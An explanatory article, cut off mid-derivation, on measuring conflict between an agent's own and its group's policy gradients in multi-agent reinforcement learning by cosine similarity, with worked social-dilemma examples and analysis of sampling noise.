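# Gradient conflict between individual and collective objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning, measured by cosine similarity

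## Why can an agent's own reward pull its learning away from what is best for the group?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several learning programs, or agents, in a shared environment. Each agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. When each agent has its own reward, an adjustment that earns one agent more can leave the group with less. Gradient conflict occurs when, at a single learning step, the direction of change that would raise an agent's own expected reward points against the direction that would raise the group's. The cosine of the angle between the two directions measures this conflict. Work on this measure is recent and scarce, but it builds on older results about how agents learn and what happens when they share a reward.

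### How an agent learns

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action, given what the agent has observed so far. In current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and the network's adjustable numbers are the policy's parameters, θ. The return is the reward summed over an episode (one play of the game from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because both the policy and the environment involve chance, the agent is trained to increase its expected return, V(θ).

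The policy gradient is the gradient of V with respect to θ. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the expected return changes with that parameter. Among all small steps of a given length, one along this vector improves the expected return most. An agent cannot compute the gradient exactly without a complete model of its world, so it estimates it from play. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) describes the standard method. For each action a that the agent took after a history h of observations, it computes ∇ log π(a|h), the direction in parameter space that makes that action more probable. It then multiplies this vector by a number that measures how well things went afterwards, averages the results over the sampled play, and moves the parameters a small distance along the average.

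The simplest choice for that number is the return from that moment on, but it is noisy, because a good return may have nothing to do with the action. Most methods therefore use the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average at that point. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and actions with a negative one become less likely. Subtracting the average reduces the noise considerably, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the average does not depend on the action.

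Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method in this family that also limits how far one update can move the policy. The usual way to extend it to several agents is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own copy of PPO on its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Amato notes that independent PPO has outperformed many methods that are more elaborate, although the standard implementations train one network shared by all agents and so are not strictly independent.

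### One shared reward, and several different ones

Whether independent learning serves the group depends first on how the agents' rewards relate to one another. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, give the usual division of games into three types. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In an adversarial game, their rewards directly oppose each other, typically summing to zero. In a mixed-motive game, the rewards are neither identical nor directly opposed, and an agent has reasons both to cooperate and to compete.

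In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2014, originally from 2000), Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that when agents share one reward and choose their actions separately, independent gradient steps are the same as a joint gradient step on that reward by a single central learner. Since the agents choose separately, the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per agent. Differentiating that sum with respect to agent k's parameters leaves only the derivative of agent k's own term. Multiplied by the return, this is exactly what agent k would have computed alone, so each agent supplies its own block of the joint gradient without knowing what the others did.

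The result holds only if the agents learn simultaneously, from the same stretch of play. Even then, the joint ascent reaches only a local optimum, which need not be the best policy or even a Nash equilibrium (a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone). A group can therefore head for a mediocre outcome even when its agents have no conflict of interest. Peshkin and colleagues show this with a small game in which the first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 if both agents then match actions and −10 if they do not. Their learners typically drifted towards the safe branch first, although all ten runs eventually came close to 10.

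When agents have different rewards, the last step of the proof fails. The ∇ log π terms are the same as before, but agent k now multiplies its term by its own return, while a learner working for the group would multiply it by the group's return. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "simultaneous gradient" for the vector that joins the agents' separate updates. Each agent's part of this vector improves that agent's own return, and in general there is no single quantity that the whole vector improves.

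In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the individual and collective gradients point in opposite directions. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test games, uses these payoffs for one of its environments: 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 to a lone defector whose partner gets −1. Suppose a player's only parameter is its probability of cooperating. Whatever the partner does, raising that probability by 0.01 lowers the player's expected payoff by 0.02 and raises the partner's by 0.04, so the average of the two rises by 0.01. The individual gradient is therefore −2 and the collective gradient is +1. Two independent learners that correctly follow their own gradients will both end up always defecting and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

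Independent learners can converge even without identical rewards. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent policy gradient converges to Nash policies in games where one common function, the potential, links the agents' incentives. For a variant called natural policy gradient, *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the separate updates amount to ascent on the potential. But the potential need not be the group's return. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is also a potential game, and its potential is highest when both players defect, so convergence does not guarantee a good outcome for the group.

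### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Most experiments on the subject use sequential social dilemmas, which are mixed-motive games in which selfish behaviour benefits an agent at first but leaves the group worse off. In these experiments, the games run for hundreds of steps on a grid, and agents see only their surroundings. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines the dilemma by comparing average payoffs. Agents must receive more when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than a lone cooperator receives when everyone else defects. Defection must also give a higher payoff than cooperation either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

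Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced the game Coins in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). Two agents, each with a colour, move around a room in which coins of both colours appear. An agent earns a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore raises the pair's total by 1, while taking one of the other colour lowers it by 1. If both agents take every coin they can reach and half the coins match, the total is about zero. Ordinary policy-gradient learners did roughly this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), collecting coins without regard to colour.

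In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. Waste accumulates in a river some distance away, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, until they stop growing. Agents can clean the river but receive no reward for doing so. In the original version by Hughes and colleagues, five agents begin each episode with the river too dirty for any apples to grow, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned.

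Suppose that several agents are already cleaning and apples are growing. A step along the individual gradient makes an agent more likely to stay in the orchard, because it collects fewer apples while at the river and others eat most of the extra apples that grow. A step along the collective gradient makes the same agent more likely to clean, provided that one more cleaner adds more apples to the group's total than that cleaner gives up. This interpretation is based on the rules, not on measurements, and it does not hold at every moment. For example, an agent beside a ripe apple helps both itself and the group by eating it. In the version by Guo and colleagues, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate. If an agent starts cleaning alone there, nobody gains any apples, so the collective gradient pushes it towards the river no more than the individual gradient does.

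In Harvest, the group needs restraint instead of work. Each apple again gives a reward of 1, and a picked apple grows back with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby. Hughes and colleagues set this probability at 0.05 per step with three or more apples within a radius of two squares, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains 1, but no apples grow there again for the rest of the episode. Everyone who would have picked there later loses apples, so the agent responsible bears only part of the loss.

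Guo and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, once on individual rewards and once on a common reward. Individual rewards led to a much lower mean return in all three games: 39 against 164 in Coins, 0 against 970 in Cleanup, and 67 against 420 in the open-map version of Harvest. In Coins, the pair trained on individual rewards picked up about 101 coins of their own colours, while the other pair picked up about 164. Some 60 coins of the wrong colour, each lowering the pair's combined return by 1, would explain the rest of the gap. Hughes and colleagues had earlier found the same failure in Cleanup and Harvest with A3C, another policy-gradient method. Neither team recorded gradients, so their results show that learning from individual rewards can lose the group nearly all of its return, but not when in training the two objectives began to conflict.

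Hughes and colleagues list several objections to giving every agent the group's reward. Agents trained this way can become lazy, since they collect reward for what others do, and the noise grows with the number of agents. The group's reward may also be unavailable, for instance for privacy reasons. Li and colleagues add that following the collective gradient can neglect individuals. In a two-player game with smooth, artificial reward functions, their collective learner reached the best total reward, but one player's own reward rose and fell repeatedly along the way. Adding the individual and group rewards also has drawbacks. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, argue that learning then swings between one objective and the other. These problems are a reason to keep track of both gradients and compare them.

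### Why measure during training

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) shows that the relation between individual skill and group welfare can reverse more than once in a single run. Its agents played a forerunner of Harvest in which they could also temporarily remove each other from play with a beam. At first they wandered almost at random, and the group's return was close to the highest it would ever reach. From about episode 900 they had become so good at picking apples that the apples ran out, and at the low point they gathered fewer than half as many as at the start. After about episode 1,500 the return recovered and slightly passed its original level. The recovery came from agents learning to shoot one another out of the game, which left fewer of them picking, rather than from restraint. Comparing only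 the start and end of the run would miss both the fall and the recovery. The agents used Q-learning, which has no explicit policy to differentiate, so the study contains no policy gradients to compare.

Coins can behave in a similar way. In one run in *D3C* (2020), whose agents learn how much weight to put on each other's rewards, the two players learned to cooperate, defected for a time, and then cooperated again. Such oscillation appeared under various settings. An agent's incentives also shift with what the other agents have learned. Guo and colleagues found that defection in Cleanup is most rewarding when enough others cooperate, whereas in Harvest an agent does better to cooperate if everyone else does. An agent's interests may therefore conflict with its group's at one stage of training and not at another, even in the same game.

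A low score is also ambiguous. The agents may have learned the behaviour their own rewards reinforce, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or they may have failed to discover something that would have benefited each of them, as when nobody ever cleans the river. Changing the rewards helps in the first case, and better exploration helps in the second. Comparing the gradients of the agent's and the group's objectives at the same parameters tests for the first possibility at any update. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, a small step along the agent's gradient makes the group worse off.

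## How is the cosine between the two gradients defined, and what does a negative value say?

Take one agent, agent i, in a group of N, and let θ stand for the parameters of its policy. Its own expected return is V_ind(θ). The group's expected return, V_col(θ), is the average of all N agents' expected returns, with agent i's included. Kim and Sycara differentiate both with respect to θ:

g_ind = ∇V_ind(θ)  and  g_col = ∇V_col(θ)

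Here g_ind is the individual gradient and g_col the collective gradient. Both treat the other agents' policies as fixed. Because both have one entry for each parameter of the same policy, they can be compared entry by entry, and the cosine similarity condenses the comparison into one number:

cos(g_ind, g_col) = ⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ / (‖g_ind‖ ‖g_col‖)

The cosine between the two gradients is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is undefined if either gradient is zero. The cosine is +1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The gradients conflict when the cosine is negative. Since lengths are positive, the cosine always has the same sign as the inner product, and Kim and Sycara's test for conflict uses the inner product alone.

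Computing the cosine over a single agent's parameters can reveal a conflict that is hidden when all agents are combined. Li and colleagues compare the simultaneous gradient, which covers all the agents, with a matching vector of the agents' collective gradients. The inner product of these vectors is the sum of the agents' separate inner products, so it can be positive even when one agent's gradients conflict. The paper also uses losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, but this reverses both gradients and leaves the cosine unchanged.

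### What a negative value means for one step

Suppose that agent i takes a small step of size η along its individual gradient while the others stay as they are. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the return as a straight line over the length of the step, gives the effect on the group:

V_col(θ + η g_ind) ≈ V_col(θ) + η ⟨g_ind, g_col⟩

When an agent takes a small step along its own gradient, the group's return changes by approximately the step size times the inner product of the two gradients. If the cosine is negative, this step lowers the group's return. Because the inner product is symmetric, a small step along the group's gradient would also lower the agent's own return.

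How small the step must be depends on how sharply the return curves. Kim and Sycara prove a lemma for objectives that are L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The lemma concerns improvement, but the same argument with the signs reversed covers harm. When the cosine is negative, a selfish step is certain to lower the group's return if

η < 2 |cos(g_ind, g_col)| ‖g_col‖ / (L ‖g_ind‖)

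The guarantee therefore covers only very short steps when the cosine is close to zero or the curvature is high. After a longer step, the group's return may rise or fall. The cosine is also local, as Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, so a negative value at one step does not determine where training will end up.

In practice, all the agents learn at once. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) expands the group's total return for this case. The paper studies a planning agent that gives extra rewards and penalties to learners in social dilemmas, choosing them by looking one learning step ahead. Without these incentives, the expansion reduces to a sum with one term per agent. Each term is the agent's step size times the inner product of its individual gradient with the gradient of the total return.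 A negative cosine thus means that the agent's own step pushes the group's return down, but the return can still rise if the other agents' positive terms outweigh that agent's negative one.

The cosine is the same whether V_col is the average return or the total. The total is N times the average, so its gradient points the same way and is N times as long, and the factor N cancels when the cosine divides by the gradients' lengths. Kim and Sycara use the average, while Baumann and colleagues use the total. The choice does matter for a method that adds the two gradients, because the longer one gets more weight. Other changes to the collective objective can change the gradient's direction. For Cleanup and Harvest, Li and colleagues include a term meant to promote equal shares, so the gradient may not point the same way as that of the average return.

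The cosine leaves out the size of the effect. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), a study of language models trained on several tasks, treats the inner product as the measure of practical interference and the cosine as what remains once scale is removed. Two near-zero gradients can have a cosine of −1, but a step along either would change very little. Working out how much the group loses at an update also requires the inner product and the step size.

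### Others must lose more than the agent gains

The group's return includes the agent's own, and this has a large effect on what counts as conflict. Let e be the effect-on-others gradient, which is the gradient of the other agents' summed returns with respect to agent i's parameters. Then

g_col = (g_ind + e) / N

and taking the inner product with g_ind gives

⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ = (‖g_ind‖² + ⟨g_ind, e⟩) / N

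Each term has a plain meaning. For a small step along g_ind, ‖g_ind‖² is the agent's own gain per unit of step size, and it is positive unless the gradient is zero. ⟨g_ind, e⟩ is what the other agents together gain or lose from the same step. The cosine is therefore negative only if

⟨g_ind, e⟩ < −‖g_ind‖²

For the cosine to be negative, the others' combined loss must exceed the agent's gain. This means that e must have a component opposite to g_ind that is longer than g_ind itself. An agent whose parameters only weakly influence the others therefore cannot be in conflict with the group, however selfishly it behaves.

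In Coins, an agent that picks up a coin of the wrong colour gains 1 and makes the other player lose 2. A policy change that only adds such pickups lowers the total reward, so the cosine is negative. If the penalty were 0.5, the same change would raise the total by 0.5 per coin and the cosine would be positive, even though the other player would still lose. Adding players can create conflict, because e sums everyone else's losses. An agent that gains 1 by taking 0.2 from each of three others creates no conflict, but taking 0.2 from each of ten others does, because their losses add up to 2.

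A stricter test uses the cosine between g_ind and e, which is negative whenever a selfish step harms the others taken together, however much the agent itself gains. Every conflict under Kim and Sycara's definition also gives a negative cosine here, but some steps that are negative here don't count as conflicts under their definition. The stricter test suits someone who wants to know whether agents are learning to exploit one another, while Kim and Sycara's suits someone who cares about the group's total and so has reason to accept a step in which one agent gains 3 and another loses 2. Even the stricter test can miss harm to a particular agent, because e is a sum and another agent's gain can offset the loss. Finding such harm would require a separate gradient for each of the others.

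When all agents receive the same reward, g_col equals g_ind and e equals (N − 1)g_ind, so both cosines are +1. In a two-player zero-sum game, e is exactly −g_ind, so the cosine with e is −1, but g_col is zero and the cosine with g_col is undefined. Kim and Sycara's measure therefore suits mixed-motive games, in which the group's total reward can change, but cannot detect conflict over a fixed total.

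### A worked example: cleaning and picking

Consider a simplified version of Cleanup with two agents, in which the first agent's policy has just two parameters. Raising the cleaning parameter by one unit costs the agent 4 and gives its partner 8. Raising the picking parameter by one unit gives the agent 2 and leaves the partner unaffected. With cleaning listed first, the gradients are

g_ind = (−4, 2),  e = (8, 0),  g_col = ((−4, 2) + (8, 0)) / 2 = (2, 1)

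The inner product of g_ind and g_col is (−4)(2) + (2)(1) = −6. The product of their lengths is √20 · √5 = 10, so the cosine is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. The condition on e also shows that the cosine is negative, because ⟨g_ind, e⟩ = −32 is below −‖g_ind‖² = −20.

A selfish step of size 0.01 lowers the cleaning parameter by 0.04 and raises the picking parameter by 0.02. The agent's return rises by 0.16 from less cleaning and 0.04 from more picking, a total gain of 0.20. Its partner's return falls by 0.32. The average return of the two changes by (0.20 − 0.32)/2 = −0.06, which exactly equals the step size times the inner product because the payoffs are linear.

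The individual and collective gradients have opposite signs for cleaning and the same sign for picking, and the cosine combines these two components. In the table, the agent's own payoffs stay fixed while the partner's gain from a unit of cleaning varies.

| Partner's gain per unit of cleaning | g_col | Cosine of g_ind and g_col | Cosine of g_ind and e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (−0.5, 1) | 0.80 | −0.89 |
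| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | −0.89 |
| 8 | (2, 1) | −0.60 | −0.89 |

If the partner gains 3 from cleaning, the cleaner loses more than that, so the group is better off without it. The selfish step then helps the group but hurts the partner, so only the cosine with e is negative. If the partner gains between 4 and 5, more cleaning would benefit the group and the selfish step reduces cleaning, but the cosine with g_col is still positive because agreement about picking outweighs disagreement about cleaning. Similarly, if the reward for a unit of picking were 6 instead of 2, with the partner's gain from cleaning back at 8, the cosine would rise from −0.6 to about 0.38 even though the conflict over cleaning would be unchanged. A positive cosine means only that the step as a whole helps the group, so in a network with many thousands of parameters it can also coexist with a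 serious conflict over one kind of behaviour.

The cosine also depends on how the policy translates parameters into behaviour. Suppose a unit change in the cleaning parameter had half as much effect on both the agent's return and the group's. The gradients would become (−2, 2) and (1, 1), and the cosine would be zero, even though the game and the agent's possible behaviours are unchanged. This zero is accurate, because a gradient learner with these parameters would change its cleaning more slowly relative to its picking, and its next small step would leave the group's return about where it was. The cosine therefore describes a particular learner in a game, and cosines from two different network designs are not directly comparable.

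### Games with a single parameter

With only one parameter, each gradient is a single slope. Dividing each slope by its length leaves only its sign, so the cosine is +1 if the slopes have the same sign and −1 if they differ. Du and colleagues illustrate this with two quantities to be minimised, (θ − 10)² and θ². At θ = −20, both fall as θ increases, so the cosine is +1. At θ = 5, the first falls and the second rises, so the cosine is −1. The two objectives conflict whenever θ is between 0 and 10, and the cosine is +1 whenever θ is below 0 or above 10.

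In the public goods game that Li and colleagues use, each of two players decides how much of a budget of 1 to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. A player who contributes one more unit gives up 1 and gets back 0.75, so the slope of its own payoff is −0.25. Its partner also receives 0.75, so the slope of the total payoff is 0.5. These slopes have opposite signs whatever the players contribute, so the cosine between them is always −1.

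Li and colleagues capped each run of their experiment at 100 steps. Over 50 runs, learners that followed their individual gradients reached an average total payoff of 2.32, and learners that followed the collective gradient reached 2.81. The total is 2 if neither learner contributes and 3 if both contribute everything. The cosine of −1 follows from the rules of the game and doesn't depend on these measurements.

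For a general multiplier c, the slopes are c/2 − 1 for the player and c − 1 for the total. When c is below 1, both are negative, so contributing lowers both the player's payoff and the total. Between 1 and 2, the player's slope is negative and the total's is positive. Above 2, even a selfish player gains by contributing. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca et al., 2026) finds the same three zones in InvestESG, a simulation in which companies decide what share of their capital to spend on limiting climate risk. The paper compares how a company's spending changes its own expected capital with how it changes the expected capital of all companies, using the derivative of each with respect to that spending. In a simplified version of the simulation, where investors never move their money and nobody has previously spent anything on mitigation, the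 paper proves that the derivative for all companies is always larger, because mitigation helps the other companies. When mitigation is ineffective, both derivatives are negative. When it is very effective, some of a company's own derivatives become positive. In between, the signs differ, and the paper identifies this zone as a social dilemma.

They also trained PPO agents in the full simulation. With mitigation at its original effectiveness, even extreme rewards for investing in climate-conscious companies barely changed the outcome. After they multiplied the effectiveness by 70, these rewards made a difference. The first finding fits a game in which the private and social incentives already agree. However, the derivatives are taken with respect to a company's actions, not the parameters of its policy, so the study parallels the one-parameter case but doesn't measure the cosine.

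In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player's only parameter was its probability of cooperating, the slopes were the same whatever the partner did. *SA-IGA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of −1, which makes the slopes depend on the partner's probability of cooperating, q. A player that cooperates gets 3 instead of the 5 it would get by defecting if its partner cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 if its partner defects. Its own slope is therefore −2q − (1 − q) = −(1 + q), which matches the general formula for games of this size in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013). The player's cooperation gives the partner 3 more if the partner cooperates and 4 more if it defects, or 4 − q on average. The slope of the two players' total payoff is the sum of these two slopes, 3 − 2q.

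Since q lies between 0 and 1, the player's own slope is always negative and the slope of the total is always positive. The cosine is therefore −1 everywhere, even at mutual cooperation, where the total is highest. But the size of the loss varies. Per unit of step size, a selfish step lowers the pair's total payoff by 3 when the partner always defects and by 2 when it always cooperates. Baumann and colleagues use learners whose probability of cooperating is an S-shaped function of the parameter. This multiplies both slopes by the same positive factor, which leaves the cosine at −1. As the player becomes certain to defect, the factor shrinks towards zero and learning almost stops, even though the cosine is still −1.

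In other dilemmas, the two gradients agree in some regions. Baumann and colleagues describe two of these dilemmas in terms of greed and fear, the two reasons to defect. Stag Hunt has fear but no greed. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Chicken has greed but no fear. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 0, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 1. The slopes below follow from these payoffs without any training.

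| Game | Slope of own payoff | Slope of total payoff | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −1 everywhere |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −(1 + q) | 3 − 2q | −1 everywhere |
| Stag Hunt | 2q − 1 | 1 + 4q | −1 if q is below ½, +1 if above |
| Chicken | 1 − 2q | 5 − 4q | −1 if q is above ½, +1 if below |

Once the partner is likely enough to cooperate, the conflict disappears in Stag Hunt but appears in Chicken. The Prisoner's Dilemma combines both games' motives for defecting, so the conflict remains whatever the agent believes about its partner.

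### Where the measure comes from

The cosine test comes from research on training one network for several purposes. Du and colleagues used it in 2018 to decide when an auxiliary task, added to speed up learning, had begun to hurt the main one. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient is not negative. When they trained a network to recognise pairs of image classes, the cosine was higher for similar pairs, such as two breeds of dog, and mostly negative for dissimilar ones, such as traffic lights and pythons. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) used the inner product of two training examples' gradients to define whether learning one example helps or harms performance on the other.

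The term "conflicting" for gradients with a negative cosine comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. They stress that conflict between tasks is not harmful in itself. A multi-task learner follows the sum of the task gradients, and a small enough step along that sum improves the combined objective even if the gradients conflict. In their account, conflict does harm when it coincides with high curvature and a large difference in the gradients' lengths. In decentralised learning, by contrast, an agent that learns only from its own reward follows g_ind alone, so a negative cosine is enough to make its next small step harmful to the group.

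Another difference is that Yu and colleagues compare the gradients of two separate tasks, whereas g_col already contains a share of g_ind. Their two tasks correspond to g_ind and e, the gradients of the agent's own return and of everyone else's. Conflict between an agent and its group is therefore a stricter condition than conflict between tasks, because e must oppose g_ind strongly enough to outweigh it when the two are added.

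Researchers still use the multi-task version. *CORD* (2026) compares two training signals for a language model that learns to shop on a simulated website. One comes from reinforcement learning and the other from distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs. The cosine was negative in 1,322 of 2,741 recorded updates, a conflict rate of 48.2%. Both signals train a single model, so this rate isn't evidence of how often agents conflict with their groups.

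Yu and colleagues suggested in their conclusion that altering gradients might also help in multi-agent optimisation. Kim and Sycara applied the idea to mixed-motive games in 2025, replacing the two tasks with an agent's own return and the group's average return. Their algorithm checks the sign of the inner product at each update and, if it is negative, removes the conflicting part of one gradient by projection. Their experiments compare the resulting returns and how evenly the agents share them.

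## How is the cosine measured from sampled play, and how far can it be trusted?

In a small matrix game, both gradients can be computed exactly from the payoffs. In Cleanup or Harvest, an agent has to estimate them from play, and the cosine between the two estimates can be far from the cosine between the true gradients. Kim and Sycara do not report the cosines from their games, so any judgment of how reliable the sign of a measured cosine is has to come from the statistics of policy gradients and from measurements in other kinds of training.

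### From recorded play to a cosine

Kim and Sycara's algorithm computes both gradients anyway, so it also serves as a recipe for measurement. For one agent the steps are:

1. All agents play with their current policies. The agent stores its own observations, actions and rewards, together with the group's average reward at each step.
2. The agent trains two value networks, or critics, on its own observations. One predicts the agent's own future return and the other predicts the group's.
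3. For each of the two reward streams, the agent computes how far each step beat its critic's prediction, δ_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t). The advantage is a weighted sum of these surprises, A_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. A smaller λ puts more trust in the critic and less in the rewards that actually followed.
4. The agent averages A_ind ∇log π(a|h) over the sampled steps to estimate g_ind, and A_col ∇log π(a|h) to estimate g_col. This takes two backward passes through the same policy network, with the same actions and different advantages.
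5. The agent records the inner product, both lengths and the cosine.

Before each round of updates, Kim and Sycara run parallel copies of the game for 1,000 steps, using 256 copies for Coins and 64 each for Cleanup and Harvest. They then split the data into 500 minibatches. If each pass over the data uses all 500, a single gradient in Cleanup is computed from about 128 steps of one agent's experience.

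PPO's clipping rule and its bonus for random behaviour can both distort the measured cosine. PPO updates the policy several times on the same data, and clipping drops a sample from the gradient once the policy has moved far enough in the direction that the sample's advantage favours. If an action was good for the agent but bad for the group, its two advantages have opposite signs, so clipping can drop the sample from one gradient and keep it in the other. Measuring before the first update on fresh data avoids this problem, because no clipping has occurred yet. Including the bonus in both objectives would add the same vector to both gradients and make them look more alike, so the measurement should exclude it.

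Zero-length gradients need their own category. If the river in Cleanup is too dirty for apples to grow, nobody earns anything. With perfect critics, both gradient estimates would then be zero and the cosine undefined. With imperfect critics, the estimates consist only of the critics' errors, so the cosine between them is meaningless, however large it is. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, count the cosine as 0 when an estimated gradient is zero. That suits their purpose, which is to average accuracy, but in a study of conflict it would record periods with no learning signal as free of conflict. The lengths of the two estimated gradients let a reader distinguish a missing signal from an absence of conflict.

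### What the agents must share

The agents do not exchange observations, actions or parameters, but each needs the group's average reward at every step, which can be broadcast as a single number. Kim and Sycara call this decentralised training and point out that methods in which agents give each other rewards commonly make the same assumption. An agent that sees only its own rewards can estimate g_ind but has no data for estimating g_col. A researcher who runs the simulation has everyone's rewards, and can therefore measure the cosine even for agents that learn only from their own. Multiplying the average reward by N and subtracting the agent's own reward also gives the data for the effect-on-others gradient e.

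The collective critic's task is harder when it has only one agent's observations. Kim and Sycara use γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a reward that arrives 50 steps after an action enters the advantage with a weight of about 5%, compared with 61% in the discounted return. The critic's predictions have to make up the difference. Suppose an agent cleans the river and the others eat the extra apples 50 steps later. The collective advantage reflects this only if the critic has learned, from the agent's surroundings alone, that cleaner water means more apples for the group. Otherwise the critic understates the value of cleaning to the group, and the measurement can miss the conflict in the game.

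### Sampling noise pulls the cosine towards zero

The accuracy of an estimated gradient is itself a cosine, the one between the estimate and the true gradient. Wei and colleagues derive an approximation for its average value q when the estimate comes from B trajectories, or episodes of play:

q ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν is the noise scale, the variance of a single trajectory's estimate divided by the squared length of the average estimate. The constant c is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient. More play reduces ν/B but does not change c, and q can never rise above c. If a critic makes systematic errors, c is less than 1.

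The cosine between two estimated gradients suffers from both inaccuracies. Suppose that g_ind and g_col come from separate batches and that neither estimate has a systematic error. The chance errors then cancel on average in the inner product, but they make each estimate longer than the true gradient, by a factor of about 1/q. The measured cosine is therefore roughly

cos(g_ind, g_col) × q_ind × q_col

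If the true cosine is −0.6 and each gradient estimate has an accuracy of 0.3, the measured cosine is around −0.05, so a serious conflict looks like no relation.

Wei and colleagues commonly found accuracies this low in single-agent control tasks. In Pendulum a policy swings up a pole, and in HalfCheetah it makes a simulated two-legged figure run. They froze the policy at many points in training, computed a reference gradient from about two million trajectories, and compared estimates from smaller batches with it. For an estimator without a critic, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum as episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. With a noise scale of 4,032, a batch of 256 trajectories gives an accuracy of about 0.24, and reaching 0.9 takes about 17,000 trajectories. The formula fitted well at batch sizes not used to fit it, with a median error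 of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

In HalfCheetah, gradient estimators that used a critic had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, but their average gradient was always less accurate in direction. The estimators that relied most on the critic became less accurate as training went on. Measuring conflict requires two critics, one for each objective, and their errors may or may not be the same.

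None of these figures comes from a game with several agents, and there are reasons to expect worse figures in such games. The other agents' random choices add noise, especially to the collective return, most of which does not depend on any one agent's action. The episodes are also longer, and Wei and colleagues show that when rewards accumulate over an episode, the standard upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the cube of the episode's length.

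Noise also varies during a run. In Pendulum, the noise scale rose sharply once the score had levelled off, because the true gradient had become small while the randomness remained. Similarly, when an agent has nearly finished optimizing its individual objective, its g_ind is close to zero, so the measured cosine drifts towards zero too. The conflict would then appear to fade even if the true angle had not changed.

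### One shared batch can reverse the sign

The procedure above estimates both gradients from the same play, so their errors are not independent. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, give a formula that shows where this matters. They compare two gradients for a language model, one based on correct answers and one based on guessed answers, computed on the same sampled responses. The gradients share the vectors ∇log π and differ only in the advantages. Applied to agents, with s_t for the vector ∇log π at sampled step t and n steps in all, their result becomes

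⟨ĝ_ind, ĝ_col⟩ = (1/n²) Σ_t Σ_u A_ind(t) A_col(u) ⟨s_t, s_u⟩

where the hats mark estimates. The cosine between the gradients is a weighted cosine between two lists of advantages. Wang and colleagues use this to bound how far wrong answers can turn the gradient, and do not discuss sampling error, but the source of bias is visible in the terms where t and u are the same step. Such a term equals A_ind(t) A_col(t) ‖s_t‖², and it is positive whenever the agent and the group both happened to do well after that step, whether or not the action had anything to do with it. If the samples are independent, the average of the whole expression is

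(1 − 1/n) ⟨g_ind, g_col⟩ + (1/n) E[A_ind A_col ‖s‖²]

The second term shrinks as the batch grows. In a small batch, though, noise makes up most of both gradients, and the measured cosine mainly reflects whether the agent's luck and the group's luck go together. Let ρ be the cosine-like correlation between the two errors. The reading is then roughly

cos(g_ind, g_col) × q_ind × q_col + ρ √(1 − q_ind²) √(1 − q_col²)

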